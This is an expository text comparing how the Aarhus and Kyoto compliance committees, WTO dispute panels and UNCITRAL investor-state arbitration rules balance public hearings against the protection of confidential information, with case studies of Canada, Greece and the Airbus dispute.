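Critics of open procedures argue that publicity hardens governments' positions. A ministry that has defended its law in front of campaigners will be embarrassed to admit later that the law needs changing. Publishing a draft finding adds to the pressure, because opponents can quote it before the government has finished responding. Officials may then spend their effort defending their record.

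The committee's early years lend this argument some support. In the first cases it decided, no government replied fully by the deadline, and some never replied. By February 2005, no party had reported its own failure to comply, though it could have done so in confidence. But the deadline for Kazakhstan and three other governments passed two months before the committee discussed any of these cases in open session, so the experience of a public hearing cannot explain their silence. Governments may have lacked staff or not taken a new committee seriously. The ozone committee received more self-reports, but some of the states that reported themselves needed its approval to obtain money, and the Aarhus committee could offer no comparable reward.

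The committee's defenders reply that openness and dialogue can go together. *Ten years a chair* (Ebbesson 2025), a former chair's reflection, argues that the committee has promoted compliance through its integrity, fair procedure and dialogue. *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties* (Bechtel 2025), a ClientEarth lawyer's preview of the Geneva meeting, calls it arguably the most effective compliance mechanism so far. Neither author is neutral, and Samvel's figures do not support much enthusiasm. But a government can change course without losing face, by correcting errors in the draft findings or by agreeing on measures with the committee before the parties vote.

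The disputes with the EU and the UK only partly fit the critics' argument. Both resisted public findings, but they fought mainly over whether and when the parties should endorse them. In Geneva the parties agreed to review the compliance procedure before their next regular meeting. The main concern was how much time governments get to study findings. The Council's account mentions no proposal to close the hearings or take the files offline. Lack of money may be a more immediate threat, since the secretariat had only about 20,000 dollars available for 2026 and warned that the shortage could affect the review.

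## The Kyoto enforcement branch: public hearings and webcasts

The Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee meets in public by default and broadcasts its open sessions on the internet, even though the protocol has more in common with the ozone treaty than with the Aarhus Convention. Governments adopted the protocol in 1997 to limit greenhouse gas emissions, and its compliance cases depend on how countries measure and report those emissions. The committee's enforcement branch can also bar a state from emissions trading without a vote of the other parties.

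### What the branch can decide

The committee has two branches of ten members each. The facilitative branch advises states and helps them find assistance. The enforcement branch decides whether industrialised states have kept to their emission limits, reported properly and met the conditions for emissions trading. Its members serve as individuals and must have legal experience. The secretariat of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), Kyoto's parent treaty, also serves the committee. The parties approved the procedure in 2005 as decision 27/CMP.1. The draft they considered, UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), sets out the details.

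Under the protocol, each industrialised state has an emissions allowance for a period of several years. A state that emits less can sell the surplus, and a state that needs more can buy it or pay for projects that cut emissions abroad. To trade or use these projects, a state needs a reliable system for calculating its emissions and an electronic registry for its emission units, among other things. If the enforcement branch finds that a state fails one of these conditions, it must suspend the state's right to do both. A state that exceeds its allowance loses the right to sell, and the branch deducts 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess.

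Unlike the ozone and Aarhus committees, the Kyoto branch makes its own final decisions. A state can appeal to the parties only if the case concerns its emission limit and it claims that the branch denied it a fair procedure. Even then, three quarters of the parties voting must agree to override the branch. A state that loses access because of a faulty registry cannot appeal.

The rules give no reason for holding hearings in public, but the branch's powers strengthen the case for it. A suspension can cost money to people outside the proceedings, such as a company that planned to sell emission units or a foreign buyer that expected to receive them, and they have an interest in knowing the reasons. Because the parties cannot review most suspensions, publicity is also one of the few checks on the branch's ten members. Defenders of the ozone committee's closed meetings argue that officials may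 speak less frankly in public. This concern is weaker for Kyoto hearings because expert reviewers have usually published the state's failings beforehand, so officials have less left to disclose.

### Public meetings and private drafting

Rule 9 of the UNFCCC's *Rules of procedure of the Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol* (2022) makes meetings public unless the branch decides, "for overriding reasons", to close all or part of one. It can do so on its own initiative or at the request of the state concerned. The rules do not define "overriding reasons", whereas the Aarhus committee may close a meeting only to protect three kinds of information.

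The draft of decision 27/CMP.1 also makes hearings public by default, but it lets the branch close one and does not require overriding reasons. The decision prevails if it conflicts with the rules. The simplest reading is that rule 9 adds a stricter test without conflicting with the decision, but a state that wanted a private hearing could argue for the looser test.

Under rule 9, paragraph 2, only members, their alternates and secretariat officials may be present while the branch drafts and adopts a decision. The branch must publish its reasons and the names of the members who took part. In the Greek case of 2008, it also published how each member had voted on whether to take up the case. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) records that in October the branch agreed to let dissenting members explain their votes in an annex to a meeting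 report.

A rule that opens meetings to the public does not cover decisions that members make without meeting. UNFCCC's *Operationalizing rule 9 of the Rules of procedure* (2007) raised the question of whether the committee wanted to close the preliminary examination to the public. In that stage, the branch decides whether a case deserves its attention. In 2008 the branch handled it electronically, so there was no discussion to broadcast, but it published the result.

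Rule 12 requires the secretariat to make all the committee's documents public, with an exception in section VIII, paragraph 6 of decision 27/CMP.1. In the 2005 draft, that paragraph lets the branch withhold information the state supplied until the branch's decision is final. Under rule 17, the state should mark what it wants withheld. If everyone uses the full time allowed, a case about access to trading takes about 12 weeks from the branch's notice to the final decision, and other cases take 28 weeks or more. During that time, the branch could hold a public hearing about documents that viewers cannot read, much as in Arvenia's second year.

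This exception only delays publication. The same paragraph allows for separate confidentiality rules, but the committee's rules of procedure do not list any information that stays secret permanently. Rule 4 requires members to swear not to disclose confidential information they learn in their work, even after they leave office. It also lets the committee suspend a member for a serious breach of independence or impartiality, but sets no specific penalty for a leak.

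### Who sees confidential emissions data

Detailed emissions data can reveal a company's output, for example if a country has only one aluminium smelter, just as production figures can under the ozone treaty. In the reports for 2000 to 2002, 13 states claimed confidentiality or combined figures to hide individual ones, according to UNFCCC's *Treatment of confidential data in the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2003). Most of the claims concerned industrial processes such as chemical and metal production.

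The expert reviewers who check each country's report see this information. The parties to the UNFCCC, the parent treaty, adopted the *Code of practice for the treatment of confidential information* (2003) in decision 12/CP.9, and the Kyoto parties later applied it to their own reviews. The secretariat has procedures for applying the code.

1. The state tells the secretariat which data are confidential and cites the laws or other grounds for protecting them.
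2. It sends the data separately and only on paper. The secretariat keeps them in a locked cabinet and does not enter them in its emissions database.
3. Only reviewers who need the data may read them, under supervision and without making copies. When reviewers from several countries meet to examine reports together, they lose access at the end of that week.
4. All reviewers sign an agreement to protect confidential data, which still binds them after the review. A reviewer with a known conflict of interest may not see the data.
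5. The reviewers leave the confidential data out of their report.

Under Kyoto's review guidelines, a state cannot use confidentiality to avoid a check altogether. Once the reviewers promise to keep the data secret, the state must show them enough to assess its figures. It can do this under its own supervision when they visit the country.

The enforcement branch works from the reviewers' published report, so it can usually question a state in public without exposing company data. But its members then have to trust the reviewers about figures they have not seen. Members can question the reviewers, and in both the Canadian and Greek cases, two of the four experts the branch invited had worked on the country's review. During a webcast, however, a reviewer could not fully explain a conclusion based on confidential data.

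This would matter most if reviewers replaced a state's emissions figure with their own estimate and the state objected, because the branch would have to settle the dispute. If the decision depended on one factory's records, the state could show them to the branch's members in a private session. The published reasons would then have to leave out the most important evidence, unless the state agreed to release it. Neither the Canadian nor the Greek case involved confidential emissions data, so neither tested this part of the system. Reviewers under the Paris Agreement now follow an updated version of the code.

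### Canada's registry

In 2008 the branch considered whether Canada had a working registry, the computer system that tracks a state's emission units. Canada had sent its first report under the protocol in March 2007. It had no registry when the reviewers visited, and it still had not connected one to the international transaction log when they published their findings on 11 April 2008.

The committee's officers assigned the case to the enforcement branch on 16 April, and the branch decided to proceed on 2 May. *Canada Facing Kyoto Probe Over Greenhouse Gases* (2008), a press report reposted by India Environment Portal, warned that Canada could lose its right to trade. Canada asked for a hearing on 22 May and sent a written defence two weeks later. On 12 June, two days before the hearing, the secretariat published an independent technical assessment that found the registry "sufficiently compliant"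 with the requirements.

The hearing took place in Bonn on a Saturday and was webcast live. UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2008) records that nobody had registered to observe it in person. The experts spoke first. One of the two lead reviewers explained the original findings and commented on Canada's new evidence, and a registry specialist discussed the technical assessment. Six Canadian officials attended. Canada acknowledged the delay and blamed its procurement process, which had not started until July 2007. It said the registry now existed and would probably begin operating around the end of the year.

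The members then drafted their decision in private and adopted it by consensus on Sunday. UNFCCC's *Decision not to proceed further* (2008) concludes that Canada had not complied when the review report came out, but that the new evidence was now enough to avoid a finding of non-compliance. The members closed the case, and Canada became eligible to trade at 9 a.m. on Monday.

The review report, Canada's defence and the technical assessment were all public, so outsiders could follow why the reviewers and the branch reached different results. The webcast also let them watch the questioning. Canada admitted the delay despite the webcast, but the reviewers had already made the missing registry public, so the admission did it little harm.

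Canada had won the case but still objected to the published reasons. On 11 July it asked the branch to delete the conclusion about its past non-compliance, arguing that the branch could decide only whether a state "is" in breach and not whether it "was". The secretariat replied in a public *Information note* (2008) that the case was over, but that Canada could have its comments added to the committee's annual report. Canada accepted, and the report contains both the original decision and the objection. Canada's effort to remove one sentence suggests that it cared about the published finding. But the branch would have published that finding even after a private hearing, so the objection does not show what effect the webcast had.

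The enforcement branch held a public hearing on Greece's case in March 2008. The reviewers doubted that Greece's system for calculating emissions would keep working as responsibility passed from an outside contractor to the environment ministry, with part of the technical work later going to another outside body. Greece described the improvements it had made, but the experts advised that reviewers needed to visit again and examine a report produced by the new system. The branch issued a preliminary finding against Greece on 6 March and confirmed it on 17 April. Greece became the first state to lose access to emissions trading under the protocol.

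Greece and Canada were both in breach when the reviewers reported, and both told the branch they had since made progress. The main difference was that Canada had an independent assessment to support its claim. Because the branch published its reasons in both cases, an outsider can compare them and judge whether it treated the two states fairly. The branch was itself concerned about the stage before the hearing, and in April 2008 it asked the full committee to consider whether different review teams were treating states consistently.

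### Who watched

The committee agreed on arrangements for observers in September 2007. Observers had to register one to two weeks in advance. They could not interfere with the meeting or contact members during the session, and they had to leave when it became private. UNFCCC's *Operationalizing rule 9 of the rules of procedure* (2010) reports that between zero and four observers registered for each meeting. The secretariat never needed its planned overflow room, but it rejected at least two people who had registered two or three days late.

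The webcasts reached more people, as these examples from the secretariat's figures show.

| Meeting | Main business | Registered observers | Webcast viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement branch, March 2008 | Greece: hearing and preliminary finding | 0 | 472 |
| Enforcement branch, April 2008 | Greece: final decision | 1 | 251 |
| Enforcement branch, June 2008 | Canada: hearing and decision | 0 | 4,385 |
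| Full committee, October 2008 | Changes to the rules of procedure | 4 | 1,365 |
| Full committee, October 2009 | Late national reports | 1 | 528 |
| Full committee and both branches, June–July 2010 | Bulgaria: final decision, and other business | 0 | 831 in total |

Canada's meeting drew about nine times as many viewers as the Greek hearing, although it was Greece that lost access to trading. Audience size was therefore a poor guide to the seriousness of the outcome. The figures also show that people could be interested in a hearing even when the public gallery was empty. Few people will travel to Bonn for a hearing about a computer registry, but many more may watch part of it online.

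The secretariat did not explain how it counted viewers, so it may have counted the same person more than once. It separated live from later viewing only for the October 2009 meeting, when 90 of the 528 viewers watched live. Some of the 4,385 viewers for Canada may therefore have watched a recording after the decision. The secretariat had no webcast figures for seven of the 17 meetings listed.

Even exact audience figures would be a poor measure of accountability, which also depends on whether anyone can use what they see to challenge the branch or the government. One journalist who understood the case might contribute more to accountability than a thousand people who watched for two minutes. A small audience might also be enough if members prepare more carefully because they know that anyone could be watching. Testing that idea would require a comparison with similar cases that the branch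 heard in private.

Written evidence from outside groups is a more direct sign of public involvement. Environmental organisations cannot start a Kyoto case, as they can under the Aarhus Convention, but they may send factual and technical information to the branch. None did so in the Canadian case or before the preliminary finding on Greece. Openness let the public follow these cases, but the evidence came from the governments and the experts.

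Webcasting was also one of several expenses, including security for observers and travel for experts, that raised the committee's supplementary budget for 2008 and 2009 by about 339,000 dollars. The practice has nevertheless continued, and UNFCCC's *Meetings and documents of the plenary of the Compliance Committee* includes a broadcast of the full committee's 2025 meeting, whose papers covered the status of national reports and the committee's own annual report.

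## WTO disputes: open hearings and protected business information

Hearings at the World Trade Organization (WTO) are closed unless the governments in a dispute agree to open them, whereas the Kyoto committee's hearings are open by default. Some WTO cases also depend on company secrets, such as the price of an aircraft.

WTO dispute settlement resembles a court more than a compliance committee, as the WTO's *Annual Report for 2008* (2009) explains. One member complains that another has broken a trade rule, and if talks fail, a panel hears both sides and writes a report. Either side may appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven people, three of whom hear each case. The reports bind both sides once the full membership adopts them, which it does unless every member objects. Other members with an interest in the case can join as third parties, and some became the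 main opponents of open hearings.

### The first public hearing

The first open hearing concerned hormones in beef. The European Union had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and in 1999 the United States and Canada imposed trade sanctions in response. The EU later did another risk assessment and adopted a new measure, but the sanctions continued, so it challenged them at the WTO. On 13 June 2005 all three parties asked for public hearings.

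The panels agreed on 1 August to open their hearings. Under the WTO's standard working procedures, panels meet in closed session, but a panel may depart from the procedures after consulting the parties, so no treaty amendment was necessary. In their decision letter, printed in the WTO's *Report of the Panel* (2010), the panels promised every WTO member at least two seats in the viewing room. They also agreed to consider an internet broadcast before their second meeting with the parties. They kept the session for third parties closed because not all the third parties had agreed to open it.

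The hearing ran from 12 to 15 September 2005 in Geneva, and the public watched it on closed-circuit television in a separate room. The WTO set aside 400 seats, according to *Information on Open Panel Meetings in WTO Hormones Dispute* (2005), a notice from the Office of the United States Trade Representative. Stephens reports in *Open Dispute Hearing at WTO Reflects U.S. Transparency Effort* that over 200 members of the public registered to attend hearings in the dispute. Canada's ambassador, Don Stephenson, said that a closed process left outsiders "to imagine the worst", the WTO (2005) reported on the first day.

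### The confidentiality rule for appeals

By June 2008 panels had held eleven open meetings, and the hormones dispute was the first of these cases to reach the Appellate Body. The treaty text was a bigger obstacle to open hearings there, because Article 17.10 of the WTO's agreement on dispute settlement provides that the Appellate Body's proceedings "shall be confidential". According to Ehring's *Public Access to Dispute Settlement Hearings in the World Trade Organization* (2008), most people had thought that public hearings would require a change to the WTO agreement.

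On 3 June the three governments asked for an open appeal hearing. Of the eight third parties that commented, Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Taiwan supported the request, while Brazil, China, India and Mexico asked the Appellate Body to refuse it. The Appellate Body held a hearing on this question alone on 7 July and granted the request three days later. The WTO published the Appellate Body's reasoning, which has four main steps.

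1. "Proceedings" means the whole appeal, from the first notice to the final report, and includes the hearing. The EU had argued that the word covered only the Appellate Body's internal work. The opponents won this point.
2. The duty of confidentiality is not absolute. Article 18.2 lets a party disclose "statements of its own positions" and requires members to protect information that another member has marked as confidential. Nobody would need to mark anything if the whole appeal were secret. The Appellate Body's published reports also summarise and quote what the parties argued.
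3. Confidentiality protects separate relationships. One is between the Appellate Body and the parties, and another is between the Appellate Body and the third parties. The parties can give up their own protection, and a third party cannot stop them. But they cannot give up a third party's protection.
4. The Appellate Body controls its own hearings. The treaty does not mention appeal hearings at all, and the Appellate Body introduced them in its working procedures. It can therefore grant a joint request that harms neither the third parties' rights nor the integrity of the appeal.

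Article 18.2 would not have been enough by itself, because viewers also hear questions from the Appellate Body's members, which are not statements of a party's position. The ruling depends on the fourth step for those questions.

Under the ruling, the Appellate Body cannot open its deliberations even if every party asks. In its view, keeping them secret protects the independence and impartiality of the appeal. The Aarhus and Kyoto committees likewise draft in private after a public hearing.

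In its request for an open hearing, the United States also pointed out that outsiders had already attended appeals (USTR 2008). The Appellate Body had held a single hearing for two appeals about American customs bonds on shrimp imports, one in Thailand's case and one in India's. Four governments that were third parties only in Thailand's case therefore sat through India's as well. The United States cited this against China's argument that only the parties and third parties could attend. But the four governments were WTO members with duties of confidentiality, so their presence is a weak precedent for admitting journalists.

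The second argument concerned private lawyers. More than ten years earlier, governments had objected when Saint Lucia wanted to bring private counsel to a hearing, warning that this would fundamentally change the system. The Appellate Body found nothing in the rules that prohibited private counsel. By 2008 private lawyers were common, as the USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement at Hearing on Open Hearing* (2008) noted.

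### How third parties keep their statements closed

At the panel stage, third parties usually speak in a separate session, so a panel can keep that session closed. An appeal hearing is harder to split into open and closed parts because third parties attend all of it and answer questions alongside the main parties. The USTR suggested four solutions.

- The Appellate Body could hold a separate session for third parties that did not want an audience.
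- It could broadcast the hearing live but group those governments' statements and answers together, so that it interrupted the broadcast only a few times.
- Technicians could switch off the broadcast each time one of them spoke. Investment tribunals under the North American Free Trade Agreement had used this method to protect company data.
- The WTO could record the hearing, edit out the closed statements and show the rest later.

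The United States preferred the second option. The Appellate Body chose a live closed-circuit broadcast that left out any third party that wanted to keep its statements confidential. Third parties that had not yet asked to speak publicly had until 18 July to do so. If a live broadcast proved impractical, the WTO would show a recording later. The first open appeal hearing was set for 28 and 29 July 2008, according to an EU press release reproduced in *The Appellate Body Opens Its Doors to the Public* (2008), a post on a trade law blog.

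This protection is limited because the Appellate Body's reports summarise third parties' arguments and often quote them, whether or not the public could watch. A government such as Brazil could keep viewers from seeing its lawyers speak, but the substance of its argument would probably appear in the report a few weeks or months later. The government mainly avoided public questioning of its officials.

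### Arguments for and against an audience

Supporters argue mainly that open hearings build public trust. The EU said that viewers would see fair and professional proceedings, and that most courts already hear cases in public. The USTR made the same comparison, citing the International Court of Justice and the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals. Such courts had dealt with nuclear weapons and genocide, which are at least as sensitive as trade.

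Open hearings also benefit other governments. A considerable share of the observers at the early hearings were delegates from developing countries. According to American officials who spoke to them, these delegates valued the chance to learn how a dispute works without the expense of joining one. Some third parties used the public viewing room to follow parts of a case from which panels normally exclude them.

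The opponents' main published objection was that Article 17.10 is an absolute rule, which would leave the Appellate Body no power to grant exceptions. Another concern was that spectators would disturb a process between governments and make it harder for them to settle. Members were also negotiating changes to the dispute rules at the time, and an early ruling could look like a way around those talks. The United States replied that it was only asking the Appellate Body to apply the existing rules.

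The United States gave an entirely favourable account of the first eleven open meetings, reporting that no observer had misbehaved and that the audience had not prevented governments from settling. Ehring, also writing in 2008, called the experience entirely successful and reported that it had led several members to change their position. In July 2019 the United States repeated its assessment almost word for word to WTO members, in a statement quoted in the blog post *Transparency in WTO Disputes*.

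Both sides in each of these disputes had agreed to open hearings, so the hearings provide little evidence of how a reluctant government would behave in public or whether it would settle less readily. The claim that openness makes governments more likely to carry out rulings has even less support. The United States wrote only of "potential benefits" for implementation and did not compare open and closed cases.

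### Open hearings since 2008

In 2008 more than a quarter of WTO disputes had public hearings, and Ehring expected the trend to consolidate. By early 2013 there had been at least 20 public hearings, according to Stephens, and at least 30 members had spoken or agreed to speak at one. Over 350 people had registered to watch at least one. Since over 200 had registered in the hormones dispute alone, the later hearings seem to have attracted rather few newcomers.

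The United States still asks for an open hearing in every WTO dispute it takes part in, but the USTR complains in *Opportunities to View Dispute Settlement Hearings* that a number of active members continue to oppose open hearings. The same page lists public hearings in an arbitration between the United States and Mexico over tuna. Mexico had objected to an open hearing in the hormones appeal, so it apparently became more willing to accept one, at least in the tuna case.

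Open hearings are also hard to attend. *Transparency in WTO Disputes* points out that "open" usually means that a person may travel to Geneva to watch, and argues that webcasts or transcripts would do much more for transparency. The USTR confirms that past recordings are not available to the public. The Kyoto committee's webcasts reached far more people than attended its meetings in person.

Appeals have stopped almost entirely because the Appellate Body has been unable to function since 2019, as members have not agreed on new appointments. The United States, which campaigned hardest for public appeal hearings, has helped prevent the Appellate Body from holding any hearings by blocking the start of the selection process. *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the 100th block came on 25 September 2026.

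A government that loses before a panel can now block the ruling from taking effect by appealing "into the void". A WTO official counted 25 such appeals, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Some WTO members use arbitration as a temporary substitute for the Appellate Body. By early 2026, this arrangement had 61 members and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*.

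WTO panels still hear cases, and they still open their hearings to the public only if the parties agree. The United States avoids case-by-case bargaining in its free trade agreements, where its partners commit to public hearings in advance. Governments make these commitments before they know which dispute might embarrass them, whereas at the WTO they decide after the dispute has begun, when each side can guess how it will look in public.

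### Two grades of secret in the aircraft disputes

Even when governments consent to an open hearing, evidence that belongs to companies may still need protection. In two long disputes, the United States challenged European subsidies to Airbus and the EU challenged American subsidies to Boeing. The panels had to examine whether the subsidies had caused the other manufacturer to lose sales, which required evidence about prices, costs and sales campaigns. Each government wanted to protect its own manufacturer's data from the other government, which had close ties to the rival manufacturer.

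WTO panels have no single set of rules for protecting business information, but a panel can add its own procedures at the request of either side. In July 2012, the panel examining whether the EU had complied with the Airbus ruling adopted detailed procedures that divide business information into two grades. They appear in an annex to its report, *Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft*.

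| | Business confidential information | Highly sensitive business information |
|---|---|---|
| Possible effect of disclosure | Harm to the source of the information | Exceptional harm to the source |
| Examples | Price trends shown as an index | Actual prices, sales campaigns, business plans and production costs |
| Readers for each main party | A list of approved people, as short as possible | At most 30 officials and 20 outside advisers |
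| Readers for each third party | At most five people, who may read it only in the parties' written submissions | None |
| Where the main parties read it | Locked government offices and up to three locked sites for outside advisers | A locked room in their own territory that the other side runs, or a secure room at the WTO |
| Electronic handling | Secure e-mail allowed | Sealed laptops or computers with no network connection |

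Suppose the average price of one Airbus model in one market falls from 100 million dollars to 92 million. The dollar prices are graded highly sensitive. An index showing the same fall, from 100 to 92, is graded as ordinary confidential information, so approved people from third parties may see it in a written submission. A general conclusion that Airbus undercut Boeing has neither grade, and the panel may publish it.

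The procedures also list information that a government may not mark as highly sensitive. The list includes government decisions and contracts for launch aid (public financing for new aircraft), except where they contain data such as prices or costs. A bank's duty of secrecy is not a sufficient reason to mark information as highly sensitive. Without these limits, a government could have put information about the subsidies themselves in the most restricted category.

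### Approved readers and locked rooms

Each government names the officials and outside advisers who need access. The other side may object to an adviser, for example because of a conflict of interest, and the panel decides within ten working days. An outside adviser may not work for an aircraft manufacturer, its suppliers or an airline, but the procedures exempt outside law firms that represent Airbus or Boeing in the case. An outside lawyer for Boeing could therefore read Airbus's prices but not pass them on to Boeing.

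Highly sensitive data are kept under especially strict conditions. The United States keeps a copy of its data in a locked room at its mission to the EU in Brussels, and the EU keeps a copy of its own at its delegation in Washington. Each side therefore controls the room where its data are held, and the other side's experts don't have to cross the Atlantic to read them. Readers may visit between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days. They may not bring recording devices, and they sign a log of what they have read. They may take away handwritten notes and aggregated results calculated on a computer in the room.

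The panel members and authorised WTO staff read the same data in a secure room in Geneva, where a combination safe holds the disks and laptops. Printed copies must be on coloured paper so that misplaced pages are easier to notice. After the case, the WTO and the parties destroy the hard drives of the computers they used.

### A hearing with cuts

The Airbus compliance panel opened part of its hearing to the public in April 2013. The WTO recorded the opening statements on 16 April and showed them on 18 and 19 April to officials, journalists, organisations and members of the public who had registered.

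A speaker who wanted to mention protected information first asked for the recording to stop. The camera crew then left the room, as did anyone without the right clearance if the information was highly sensitive. Afterwards the panel asked both governments to confirm that the recording contained no protected information. Either government could review the recording and have a passage deleted as protected information, and the procedures did not require the panel's approval.

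Third parties that agreed to be recorded spoke first, and the others followed in closed session. The public showing included the oral statements but not the panel's questioning of the main parties, which was the part most likely to expose a weak argument. The public had seen much more of the hormones hearings because that case did not depend on business secrets; the USTR noted that the panel's files contained no confidential business information.

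A government that files a written submission containing protected information must also supply a version without it that is detailed enough for a reader to follow the argument. If the governments disagree over whether this version is good enough, the panel decides. The panel may draw conclusions from the protected information but may not disclose it in its report. In *United States*, the WTO compliance report on Boeing adopted in 2019, asterisks mark deleted business information and a separate label marks highly sensitive passages. According to the WTO's report on the appeal, the panel placed some of the highly sensitive passages in a confidential appendix.

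Readers of the public report usually cannot check a conclusion about prices, but the opposing government's lawyers have read the confidential figures and have a strong incentive to challenge a bad calculation. Their scrutiny is a stronger check than the ozone committee had in its early years, when no government formally challenged another's figures. It depends on an opponent with the money and expertise to do the work, as the United States and the EU both had.

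### Who decides what is secret

The government that submits information makes the first decision about whether it needs protection. Under the Airbus procedures, the information must not be publicly available, and the government must believe that disclosure could, "in the Party's view", harm the information's source. The higher grade of protection requires exceptional harm. The governments promise to use the labels with restraint. They must also apply the higher grade to the listed types of data about either side's aircraft manufacturers, so the United States cannot expose Airbus's prices by submitting them itself.

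If either main party objects to a label, the panel decides. The panel cannot simply publish information it considers wrongly marked. The government that submitted it may lower the grade, remove the label or withdraw the information, and the panel then returns or destroys anything withdrawn. A government can therefore always keep a document secret, but it may have to give up using it as evidence, which discourages exaggerated claims when the document helps its case.

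The test leaves much to the government's judgment, and nobody represents the public when the parties argue about a label. The opposing government can already read the information, so it has little to gain from making it public unless the restrictions hinder its work. Third parties and journalists have no right to object. Still, the Airbus procedures allow more outside control than the ozone treaty does.

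These procedures protect information that a government is willing to submit. If the EU needed to supply documents it had classified for security reasons, it would have to propose suitable safeguards, and the panel would adopt them as far as possible. Whether to draw adverse inferences when a government refuses to supply security information is a separate question, which international courts have had to consider.

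The procedures are less precise about enforcement than about laptops and coloured paper. Each government is responsible for its own approved readers, whose duty of secrecy has no end date. Outside advisers can face discipline from their professions, and WTO staff are subject to the organisation's rules of conduct. The procedures set no penalty for a government whose officials leak protected information. In the Airbus case, the EU accused the United States of breaking the procedures and of gaining unauthorised access to European business information. The panel ruled on both complaints in June 2013. Three months later, it ruled on an EU request for extra protection before the EU answered a single question.

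## Investor-state arbitration: the UNCITRAL transparency rules and the Mauritius Convention

Investor-state arbitration lets a foreign company bring a claim against a government before a tribunal formed for that one case. Governments agree to it in investment treaties, in which they promise to protect each other's companies. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has transparency rules for these cases, which took effect in April 2014. Where they apply, hearings are public, and the company and the government cannot close them even by agreement. WTO hearings, by contrast, are public only if the governments in the dispute consent. The UNCITRAL rules do not automatically cover treaties concluded before April 2014.

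### A private procedure for public disputes

An investment treaty usually lets the company choose among several sets of arbitration rules, including one from UNCITRAL and one from the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Most of the available rules were designed for commercial disputes between private parties, according to CCSI's *New UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules on Transparency* (2013), a favourable commentary from a research centre at Columbia University. They kept hearings closed unless both sides consented. UNCITRAL's 1976 rules also required both sides' consent to publish the award, the tribunal's final decision.

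Arbitration was never completely secret, since either side could usually publish its own pleadings and ICSID kept a public register of its cases. But outsiders depended on what the company and the government chose to reveal, even when a case concerned an important public policy or exposed corruption. Energy disputes show why outsiders might care about a case. Investors had brought 162 cases under the Energy Charter Treaty by December 2023, according to Mondaq's *What Options Remain For Investor-State Arbitration Under The ECT?*, and campaigners argued that the treaty hindered action on climate change.

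Some governments opened their cases to the public before UNCITRAL had transparency rules. In October 2003 Canada announced that it would consent to public hearings in investment cases under the North American Free Trade Agreement, and the United States and Mexico made similar declarations. UNCITRAL's member states made transparency a priority in 2008, began negotiating the rules in 2010 and adopted them in July 2013.

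Delegations disagreed over how widely the transparency rules should apply. UNCITRAL's *Settlement of commercial disputes* (2011), a draft with notes from the secretariat, records that some delegations had wanted only guidelines and accepted binding rules on the understanding that a treaty would have to adopt them expressly. Under the final text, the rules apply to any case brought under UNCITRAL's arbitration rules and a treaty concluded on or after 1 April 2014, unless the treaty's parties exclude them. For an older treaty, the states concerned or the two sides in the case must agree to use them.

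### What the public can read and watch

The rules (UNCITRAL, 2014) provide for a public online repository, to be run by UNCITRAL. Once the government receives a claim, the repository publishes the names of the two sides, the economic sector and the treaty, so the public learns of the case even if the two sides settle before the tribunal is formed. The repository publishes the notice of arbitration, which sets out the claim, after the tribunal is formed, because until then nobody can rule on whether it contains confidential information.

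The rules divide the other documents into three groups.

| Documents | When the public can see them |
|---|---|
| Written arguments from both sides and from outsiders, any list of exhibits, hearing transcripts, and the tribunal's orders, decisions and awards | Automatically |
| Expert reports and witness statements, without their exhibits | When any person asks the tribunal for them |
| Exhibits and all other documents | If the tribunal decides to release them after consulting both sides |

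Some delegations feared that publishing witness statements would expose witnesses to intimidation. Others replied that readers might not understand the outcome without the statements. Under the compromise, a single request is enough to put a statement in the repository, where anyone can read it, but the rules provide only for requests made while the tribunal still exists. A standing compliance committee could answer such requests years after a case.

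The 2011 draft would have let the tribunal close a hearing after consulting the two sides. The final rules removed that general power. A tribunal may close only the part of a hearing that would reveal protected information or endanger the integrity of the case, or as much of the hearing as necessary if the practical arrangements for public access fail. The transcript of a closed part still becomes public, without the protected passages.

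Outsiders can also ask to file written arguments. An environmental group, for example, must disclose its links to either side. It must also name anyone who helped pay for the submission and any major recent funder, such as one that provided around 20 percent of its annual budget. The tribunal then considers whether the group has a significant interest in the case and can add something that the two sides have not. By contrast, the tribunal must allow other states in the treaty to file arguments about what the treaty means, unless these would disrupt the case or unfairly harm one side.

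### Who decides what stays secret

Article 7 of the rules protects four kinds of information from publication:

- confidential business information;
- information that the investment treaty itself protects;
- information protected by law, which means the respondent government's own law for that government's information and whatever law the tribunal considers applicable for anyone else's;
- information whose release would impede law enforcement.

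Anyone who submits a document can ask for protection, but the tribunal decides whether the information qualifies. It must consult both sides first, and it sets the deadlines and the procedure for redactions. The more detailed procedure in the 2011 draft shows how a tribunal might organise this.

1. Whoever files a document marks the passages that need protection and supplies a redacted version.
2. The other side has 30 days to object or propose different redactions.
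3. The tribunal rules on the dispute.
4. If it refuses a redaction, whoever filed the document has 30 days to withdraw all or part of it, or to resubmit it in a form that follows the ruling.

The final rules dropped the fixed deadlines but kept the tribunal's power to decide redaction requests and a party's right to withdraw the disputed material. Suppose a mining company's statement of claim gives its cost per tonne and describes a private meeting with a minister, and the company asks the tribunal to redact both. The tribunal accepts that the cost is a business secret but finds no ground for hiding the meeting. The company must then allow the passage about the meeting to be published or withdraw it. Governments in the Airbus dispute faced the same choice when the panel rejected a confidentiality designation.

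Only someone who introduced a document voluntarily may withdraw it. If the tribunal orders a ministry to give the mining company an internal memo and the company files it as evidence, the ministry cannot withdraw the memo. To keep it confidential, the ministry would have to show that one of the four categories covers it, or rely on the separate exception for national security.

As in the Airbus dispute, journalists have no procedure for challenging secrecy claims. This could matter when the same passage would embarrass both the company and the government. The tribunal can review a claim on its own initiative, and the two sides cannot agree to set the rules aside unless the treaty allows it. Other states party to the treaty have no right under the rules to read the protected passages, whereas the ozone and Aarhus procedures let other parties see much of what the public cannot.

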